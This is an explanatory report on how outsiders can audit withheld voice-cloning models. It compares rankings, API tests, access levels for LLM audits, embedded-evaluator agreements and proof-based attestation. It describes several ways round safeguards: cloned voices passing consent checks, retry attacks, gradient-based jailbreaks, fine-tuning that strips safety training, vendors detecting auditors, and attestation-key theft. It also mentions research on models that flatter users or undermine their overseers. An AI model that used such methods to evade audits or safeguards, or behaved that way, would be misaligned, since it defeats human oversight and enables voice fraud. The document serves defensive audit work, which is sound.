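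To watch for such changes, a tester can send the same clips and texts every week. Since the speakers and texts stay the same, only the variation between attempts matters. If its standard deviation is 0.04, the difference between two weeks' averages over 100 clips has a standard error of

0.04 × √(2 / 100) ≈ 0.006.

A fall of 0.02 would clearly show the tester that something had changed, but not whether it was the model, its settings or the processing of the reference clip.

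The vendor could also recognize an auditor's account and give it better service, for instance by making more attempts at each clip. An auditor can check by sending the same inputs from an account the vendor knows is the auditor's and from one that looks like an ordinary customer's. If the two sets of clips have similar scores, special treatment is less likely, at least on that day. Saving the date, any version name in the response and all of the audio lets others recompute the scores even after the vendor retires the model.

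### Public rankings

Some organizations test many voice models and publish rankings. They differ in whether they accept withheld models and whether they measure cloning.

Hugging Face's *Open TTS Leaderboard* (2026) covers multilingual speech and voice cloning but concentrates on open-source models, which outsiders can run to repeat the tests. Withheld models fall outside that focus.

TTS Arena accepts withheld models because the vendor can supply an API instead of the model itself. A visitor types a sentence, two anonymous models read it, and the visitor picks the one that sounds more human. The vendor can't prepare for sentences that visitors make up on the spot. But visitors judge only naturalness, so a high rank is weak evidence that a model can copy a particular voice.

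The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess. In the usual version, model A's expected chance of beating model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time. After each vote the winner gains points and the loser gives up points, with bigger changes after a surprise. If a vendor improves or weakens the model behind its API, the rating adjusts only gradually, and for a while it describes a mixture of two systems. When TTS Arena launched its second version, it discarded the old votes and started every model afresh. Vendors can also enter models under a codename, so they could choose among private versions as companies did on Chatbot Arena.

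Later changes to a model behind an API can't alter the results of a fixed set of comparisons. Askable Labs (2026) collected listeners' preferences among 17 models in 901 sessions with 725 people. It verified the listeners' identities, randomized which side each recording appeared on, and included genuine human recordings. Each session had 12 to 20 comparisons, for a total of about 10,800 to 18,000 across all sessions. The results come from a fixed October 2026 release, so customers may no longer be able to buy the system that listeners heard.

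*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* describes a similar comparison for Indian languages. Listeners chose between two recordings and judged them on six qualities, including expressiveness, noise and hallucinations. The ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a strength s and sets A's chance of beating B at s_A / (s_A + s_B). Unlike a running Elo rating, it fits all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter. The quality judgments help explain why a system won, which is useful when one voice is lively and another is easier to understand.

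tts-bench does test cloning. It gives 26 paid APIs the same prompts as its open models and publishes the clips beside the scores and prices. Visitors can listen for themselves, and the site also collects blind votes on cloned voices. It keeps the paid services on a separate board and doesn't rank them against models that it runs on its own machines. For a withheld model, published clips from an outside tester are better evidence than the vendor's own selection, because the vendor had no chance to choose among them after hearing the results. It could still have made several attempts inside the API.

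The ranking that comes closest to testing a cloning claim is Hume's Voice Replication Leaderboard, from 10 September 2026. According to Le Fil IA, three human raters scored 11 models from 1 to 5 on 25 reference voices and seven prompts. Fish Audio's s2-pro came first for voice likeness (4.03), followed by Cartesia's Sonic 3.5 (3.70) and ElevenLabs' Multilingual v2 (3.68). Eleven v3, a newer ElevenLabs model, came last (2.91). Cartesia's Sonic 3.6 beta scored highest for naturalness (4.36) but came only eighth for likeness, which is a good reason not to choose a cloning model from a general quality ranking.

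Le Fil IA calls this ranking independent, but Hume sells voice models and cloning, and it chose the voices, the prompts and the competitors' settings. The results may still be right, and publishing the recordings with each rater's scores would let others check them. Small gaps between models deserve little attention. If the difference between two models varied from voice to voice with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the average difference over 25 voices would be 0.06, three times the gap between second and third place.

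The ranking was also soon out of date. Eighteen days later, Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026) announced a new ElevenLabs model in *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model*. They say its cloning is more authentic and consistent, and that about 75% of listeners preferred it to competing models in blind tests. A score for Eleven v3 can't confirm or refute those claims, so a buyer would need a new test of v4.

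### Safeguards

Released recordings don't show whether the vendor would let a stranger clone someone's voice without permission. Consent checks and refusals happen before the service makes any audio, so an auditor has to test the service.

Vendors vary widely in how they check that a customer has the right to clone a voice. Le Fil IA reports that Cartesia and Inworld ask customers to declare that they have the rights. ElevenLabs requires a live reading for professional clones, and Fish Audio verifies ownership in real time. PatientDesk also uses a live reading of a random sentence, which is drawn from about three million combinations and expires after 15 minutes.

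An obvious attack is to have a cloned voice read the sentence. PatientDesk's API refuses to synthesize any sentence that is waiting for a reading, but this can't stop someone from using another company's model. An auditor could try that attack with a speaker who has agreed to it. Retries are also worth testing. In PatientDesk's trial, the voice check accepted 0.45% of pairs of different speakers. If an attacker could make 100 independent attempts at that rate, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

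1 − 0.9955¹⁰⁰ ≈ 36%.

A limit on attempts would greatly reduce the risk, while an attacker who picked a similar voice would increase it.

To test refusals, the auditor can submit requests that the vendor's policy forbids, such as a fraud script in a volunteer's cloned voice. Jin and colleagues gave open models scripts from real scam calls, and word errors generally rose less than they did with messy text. The models evidently read most of the words aloud, so a vendor that wants to block such scripts needs a filter around the model. A service that refuses all 60 of 60 forbidden requests could still have a failure rate of about 5%, because a service that fails 5% of the time has a 4.6% chance of refusing all 60. The auditor should also include harmless requests, since a service that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of forbidden ones.

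To check labels and watermarks, an auditor needs audio newly downloaded from the service. PatientDesk labels every response as AI-generated in its headers, which are sent alongside the audio, so anyone who saves and forwards only the audio loses the label. Saygili and colleagues say that the company doesn't yet watermark the sound itself. If a vendor claims to use a watermark, the auditor needs the watermark detector, new audio from the API and genuine recordings to measure false alarms. The compression settings in RVCBench would make a reasonable first test of whether the watermark survives ordinary use.

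With only recordings, an auditor can test how well existing deepfake detectors recognize a model's clones. Jin and colleagues ran nine detectors on genuine speech and clones from their 18 models. The median equal error rate was 0.67% for OZSpeech and 41.33% for Qwen3-TTS. Random guessing would give 50%. Differences in recording conditions may have helped the detectors, so an auditor should match the genuine and cloned recordings as closely as possible. Even then, a low error rate applies only to the detectors tested and to audio that nobody has altered to evade them.

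## How does this compare with the way other AI models are audited?

Auditors of large language models can usually query the model themselves rather than rely on released outputs. In the autumn of 2026, two leading developers also agreed to let some auditors work on site. Most of these audits look for rare or hidden dangers, which requires deeper access than checking an average score.

### Levels of access

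*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies audits by what the auditor can see and do. With black-box access, the auditor can submit inputs of their choice and study the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to an output), the gradients (which show how small changes would affect the result) and the ability to fine-tune the model. Grey-box access provides only some of this internal information. "Outside-the-box" access covers material around the model, such as source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

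An outputs-only audit ranks below all of these, because the vendor both chooses the inputs and runs the model. Each kind of deeper access would let an auditor check something about a voice-cloning claim that the recordings can't show. Queries show how the system handles new speakers. With the weights, an auditor can test the model without the retries and sound processing that a service adds. Gradients can also expose weaknesses in a safeguard. For example, *Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models* used them to help clone voices without the withheld encoder.

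Access to documents and staff, known as outside-the-box access, could settle the questions about selection. An auditor could learn from generation logs how many attempts the vendor made at each sentence, and from training records whether the test speakers were in the training data. An employee might mention that someone replaced the bad clips before the release. But documents alone don't let an auditor run the model, so outside-the-box access complements the other kinds of access rather than replacing them.

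### The argument that queries are not enough

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only query a model will miss important failures. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. If a model misbehaves on one input in a million, a random test of 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of finding the fault. The fault may also depend on a hidden trigger that no ordinary test would include.

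An auditor using queries also tests the whole service at once, and can't tell whether the model refused a harmful request or a separate filter blocked it. This matters if the developer later removes the filter, or if someone steals the model without it. Developers who know the test questions in advance can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

White-box access gives the auditor better ways to search for failures. With gradients, a program can work out which change to an input would push the model towards one, instead of trying changes blindly. Researchers built several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using the gradients of an open model, then trying the attack on the closed one. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed, since a small number of harmful examples can undo much of a model's safety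 training.

Looking inside a model can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. Querying the chatbot may or may not produce examples of flattery. An auditor with access to its activations could test whether any classifier can recover the user's politics from them. If none can, the chatbot is unlikely to be adapting its answers to the user's politics.

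Outside-the-box access, such as access to training data and records of the developer's tests, helps auditors trace a problem to its source. Researchers who examined widely used public training sets found hateful and child-abuse material that the sets' creators had overlooked. Knowing which tests the developer has already run also lets auditors focus on different ones.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to queries. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because such access provides evidence about the specific system, works for any kind of model and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. It also argues that query results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee holds only if the auditor gets the same service as everyone else, and a vendor could recognize the auditor's account and treat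 it differently.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since the access an auditor needs depends largely on the claim being tested. Random sampling works well for claims about an average over a defined group of speakers. A few hundred fresh clips can estimate a model's average similarity without access to its weights. A claim that a service never clones a voice without consent is about the worst case, and no finite number of successful tests can prove it without further assumptions. The argument for white-box access is therefore much stronger for safeguards than for similarity scores.

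The timing of an audit matters as well as its depth. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, objects to audits that examine only the final version of a model shortly before release. It points out that a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can see by testing the model.

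### Security, trade secrets and cost

The main objection to deeper access is that auditors could leak the model or the developer's methods. Rivals would benefit from the secrets, and criminals could use a stolen model without its safeguards. For Kyutai or Mistral, a leak of the voice encoder would defeat the purpose of withholding it. Developers have also argued that deep access is unnecessary. In a 2021 submission, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

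To keep a model's weights secure, a developer can let auditors use them without handing over a copy. It runs the auditors' programs on its own servers and returns only the results, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. This needs careful design because some results contain enough information to reconstruct the weights. Under another proposal, auditors develop their tests on a mock model, and the developer then runs the finished tests on the real one.

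Auditors can also work on site under supervision. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors routinely handle confidential records under contracts and professional rules. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer's employees may be a greater risk to its secrets than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another.

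Auditing organizations are still targets for attackers. In August, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up charges. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. METR (2026) wrote in February that it shares information about an unreleased model only with the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by a codename.

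Deeper audits also take far more work. Transcribing the 1,088 English clips of a Seed-TTS test takes about 24 minutes on one graphics processor at the speed of LAION's selection experiment. Apollo's current project at OpenAI involves six people for four months, or 24 person-months of specialist work. A small voice company could not easily host such a team, and few customers would need one just to check a similarity score.

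### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Instead, outside evaluators examine the information and publish their conclusions.

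EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have workspace and equipment at Anthropic, and access to internal tools similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. They can presumably decide what to investigate with those tools. METR publishes the findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, but it also decides which information falls into those categories.

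These terms give METR more independence than it had before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic also had the right to redact any part of their review or stop its publication, though it redacted nothing.

Under the new arrangement, by contrast, Anthropic did use its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The evaluators were free to state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR had the right to say that evidence had been redacted, and it published a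 table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers of such a report have to trust METR's judgment because they can't examine much of the evidence themselves. An outputs-only audit addresses a much smaller question, but anyone with the recordings and the scoring tool can repeat it without trusting the auditor.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first "embedded assessors". Each has its own task and limits.

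METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which the model learns from rewards). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities, and so choose its tests, within the run OpenAI chose and the agreed access.

Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine the people or systems that control them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists four areas to examine, including whether training rewards this behaviour and whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers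 can judge.

Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also can't publish something it learned from talking to OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. In a voice audit under the same terms, an engineer could tell the auditor that staff had picked the best clips, but the auditor would need the logs or the vendor's confirmation to publish that.

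Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will assess OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Its announcement, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, describes the terms more fully than is usual. The work lasts six weeks from early December, and Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant more access, though Transluce will publish its requests and any refusals. Transluce controls the report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information.

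Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. Its unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under a similar rule for voice models, an evaluator could test an unreleased system, but customers would see results only for the one on sale.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work, and he notes a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. Its help may be valuable, but the arrangement is less clearly an independent audit than the other three.

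Some researchers say the programme falls short of what OpenAI promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", and Transluce says its access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

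Auditors and companies also negotiate over time to fix problems before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time for the company to fix problems before the findings become public. That is sensible for a security flaw, but an auditor should publish the original voice score even if the vendor has since improved the model, because customers may have relied on the earlier claim.

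Outside testing continues alongside these agreements. OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4 and lets them apply their own methods. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the report, all four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and, except where noted, withheld nothing else that was important to its conclusions.

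### The European code of practice

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its requirements for external evaluation cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Voice-cloning models are probably far below this threshold.

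A developer that signs the code agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, in addition to its own tests. The developer can skip the external evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

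Under the code, access should suit the test and can include activations, gradients and information about the training data. The code suggests that 20 working days are enough for most evaluations. After release, developers should also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to one with the fewest safeguards. They can provide this access through an API, on their own premises or on hardware they supply, so the code doesn't require them to hand over the weights.

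A voice vendor could voluntarily adopt a small version of these rules. It could give a few qualified testers free API access, including a setting without retries, and agree to let them publish the scores.

### Proving which model made a recording

Cryptography can link an output to a model without revealing the weights. A hash commitment can fix a set of weights or recordings in advance, but it can't show that the weights produced the recordings. A zero-knowledge proof can show this, because it lets a checker verify that a statement is true without seeing the secret information behind it.

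Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that does this for text. It uses a zkSNARK, a kind of zero-knowledge proof that is short and that anyone can check later without further contact with the prover. Applied to voice cloning, the process could look like this:

1. The vendor publishes a commitment to the weights of the complete system, including the encoder for reference clips.
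2. The auditor chooses the reference clips, target texts and random seeds.
3. The vendor generates each recording and a proof that the committed weights produced it from those inputs.
4. The auditor checks the proofs and scores the recordings.

Checking can take much less work than running the model. Most of a neural network's work is multiplying large grids of numbers, and a method from the 1970s illustrates how someone can check a multiplication cheaply. Suppose a vendor claims that multiplying grids A and B gives C, and that each grid has 4,096 rows and columns. Redoing the multiplication in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion small multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random list r of zeros and ones and test whether

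A(Br) = Cr,

which takes about 50 million. If C is wrong, each random list exposes the error at least half the time, so 20 lists would all miss it less than once in a million. In this simple version, the checker has to see the grids, one of which would contain the weights. A zkSNARK uses more advanced mathematics to check the computation against the commitment, so the weights stay secret.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that producing the proof has an overhead of 70 to 95 times. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives a speed of 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its weights for each token, so a model of the same size that used all of them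 would be much slower to prove.

This overhead is too high for every customer's request but could be acceptable for an audit. LAION's voice model took about 2 seconds to generate a clip, or 36 minutes for 1,088 clips. If the same overhead applied, generating and proving all of them would take between 42 and 57 hours on one processor. This estimate is rough because a voice model would need its own proof software, and the audio decoder could take more or less computation to prove than the rest of the model.

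The auditor has to choose one seed per item after the commitment, so that the vendor has only one permitted result for each item. If the vendor chose the seeds, it could release only its best attempts, each with a valid proof. The proof also has to cover every part that affects the sound, because a vendor that proved only the language model could still change the recording in the decoder or with an equalizer.

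Proofs could also help when speakers don't consent to publication. The vendor could commit to the clones, keep them private and prove that the scoring tool gives them a certain average similarity. Outsiders would know the score without receiving audio they could misuse, but they couldn't listen to the clones or check the score with a second embedding model.

### Attested secure hardware

Secure hardware can provide similar evidence with much less computation. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to read or alter. The processor hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip, producing a signed statement called an attestation. If the program also records the hashes of the weights, the inputs and the output, the auditor can check which model produced the recording.

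The model runs at close to its normal speed because the processor doesn't have to build a mathematical proof of every step. The arrangement can keep the vendor's weights hidden from the auditor. It can also hide the auditor's test clips until the recordings are finished, so the vendor can't tune the model to them.

But the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. In October 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract attestation keys from up-to-date Intel server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Someone with such a key can sign false attestations. The attack requires physical access, which a vendor has to its own servers, so an auditor should prefer a machine in a data centre the vendor doesn't run.

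Neither method shows that a test was good. A proof confirms that the model produced a clip, even if the clip is silent. It is equally valid for easy and hard clips, and it doesn't show how the clones sound to listeners or whether the test speakers were in the training data.

The commitment also doesn't guarantee that customers get the same model. For that, the vendor would have to provide proofs or attestations for customers' recordings too, at least for a random sample that it couldn't predict.

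### When the output is enough

An auditor can check some claims from the output alone. OpenAI posted a large set of mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, and some include proofs that a computer can check. In a language such as Lean, the author writes every step in a form that a small program can test against the rules of logic. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem is true whether a student, a withheld model or a random process wrote the proof.

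Selecting which results to release does no harm here, because the theorems would be just as true if OpenAI had discarded a thousand failed attempts for every successful one. A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, but can do so without access to the model.

When an AI model proves a theorem, one valid proof is enough to establish the result. Released recordings are likewise enough to check a claim that those recordings average 0.75 in similarity. They can't establish that a voice-cloning model usually scores 0.75 if they were selected, even if there are a thousand of them.

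The same distinction applies to mathematics when the claim is about the model. Correct proofs show that the theorems are true, but not how often the model succeeds. To estimate that, an outsider would need to know every problem the model attempted and how many times it attempted each.

### The arrangements side by side

| Arrangement | What it verifies | What outsiders must trust | Cost | Risk of misuse |
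|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released samples and a scoring tool | The score of those recordings | How the vendor made and chose them | Minutes of computing | Anyone can copy the published clones |
| Blind challenge | Results on inputs the entrant hadn't seen | That the entrant used the model it sells and didn't pick the best attempts | Organizers, speakers and listeners | Low if the audio stays private |
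| API test | The service's output for new speakers and texts | That the vendor treats the auditor like any customer | A few dollars, plus the work of finding speakers | People can abuse an API with weak consent checks |
| Weights on the vendor's servers | The model's behaviour under the auditor's settings, including some hidden weaknesses | That the product uses the same weights | Probably weeks of specialist work | A leak of the weights or encoder |
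| Embedded evaluators | Training, internal tests and company practice, within the agreed scope | The evaluators' judgment where the company redacts evidence | Months of specialist work | A leak of the model or trade secrets |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That the committed weights produced each recording | The cryptography, and that customers get the same model | 70 to 95 times the usual computing for text, unknown for voice | The weights stay secret, but people can copy any published clones |
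| Attested hardware | That the named software and weights produced each recording | The chip's manufacturer and the security of the machine | Close to the usual computing | The same as for a zero-knowledge proof, unless someone breaks into the hardware |
| Computer-checked mathematical proof | The theorem, as formally stated | The checking program, and that the formal statement has the intended meaning | Usually little computing | Very low for most theorems |
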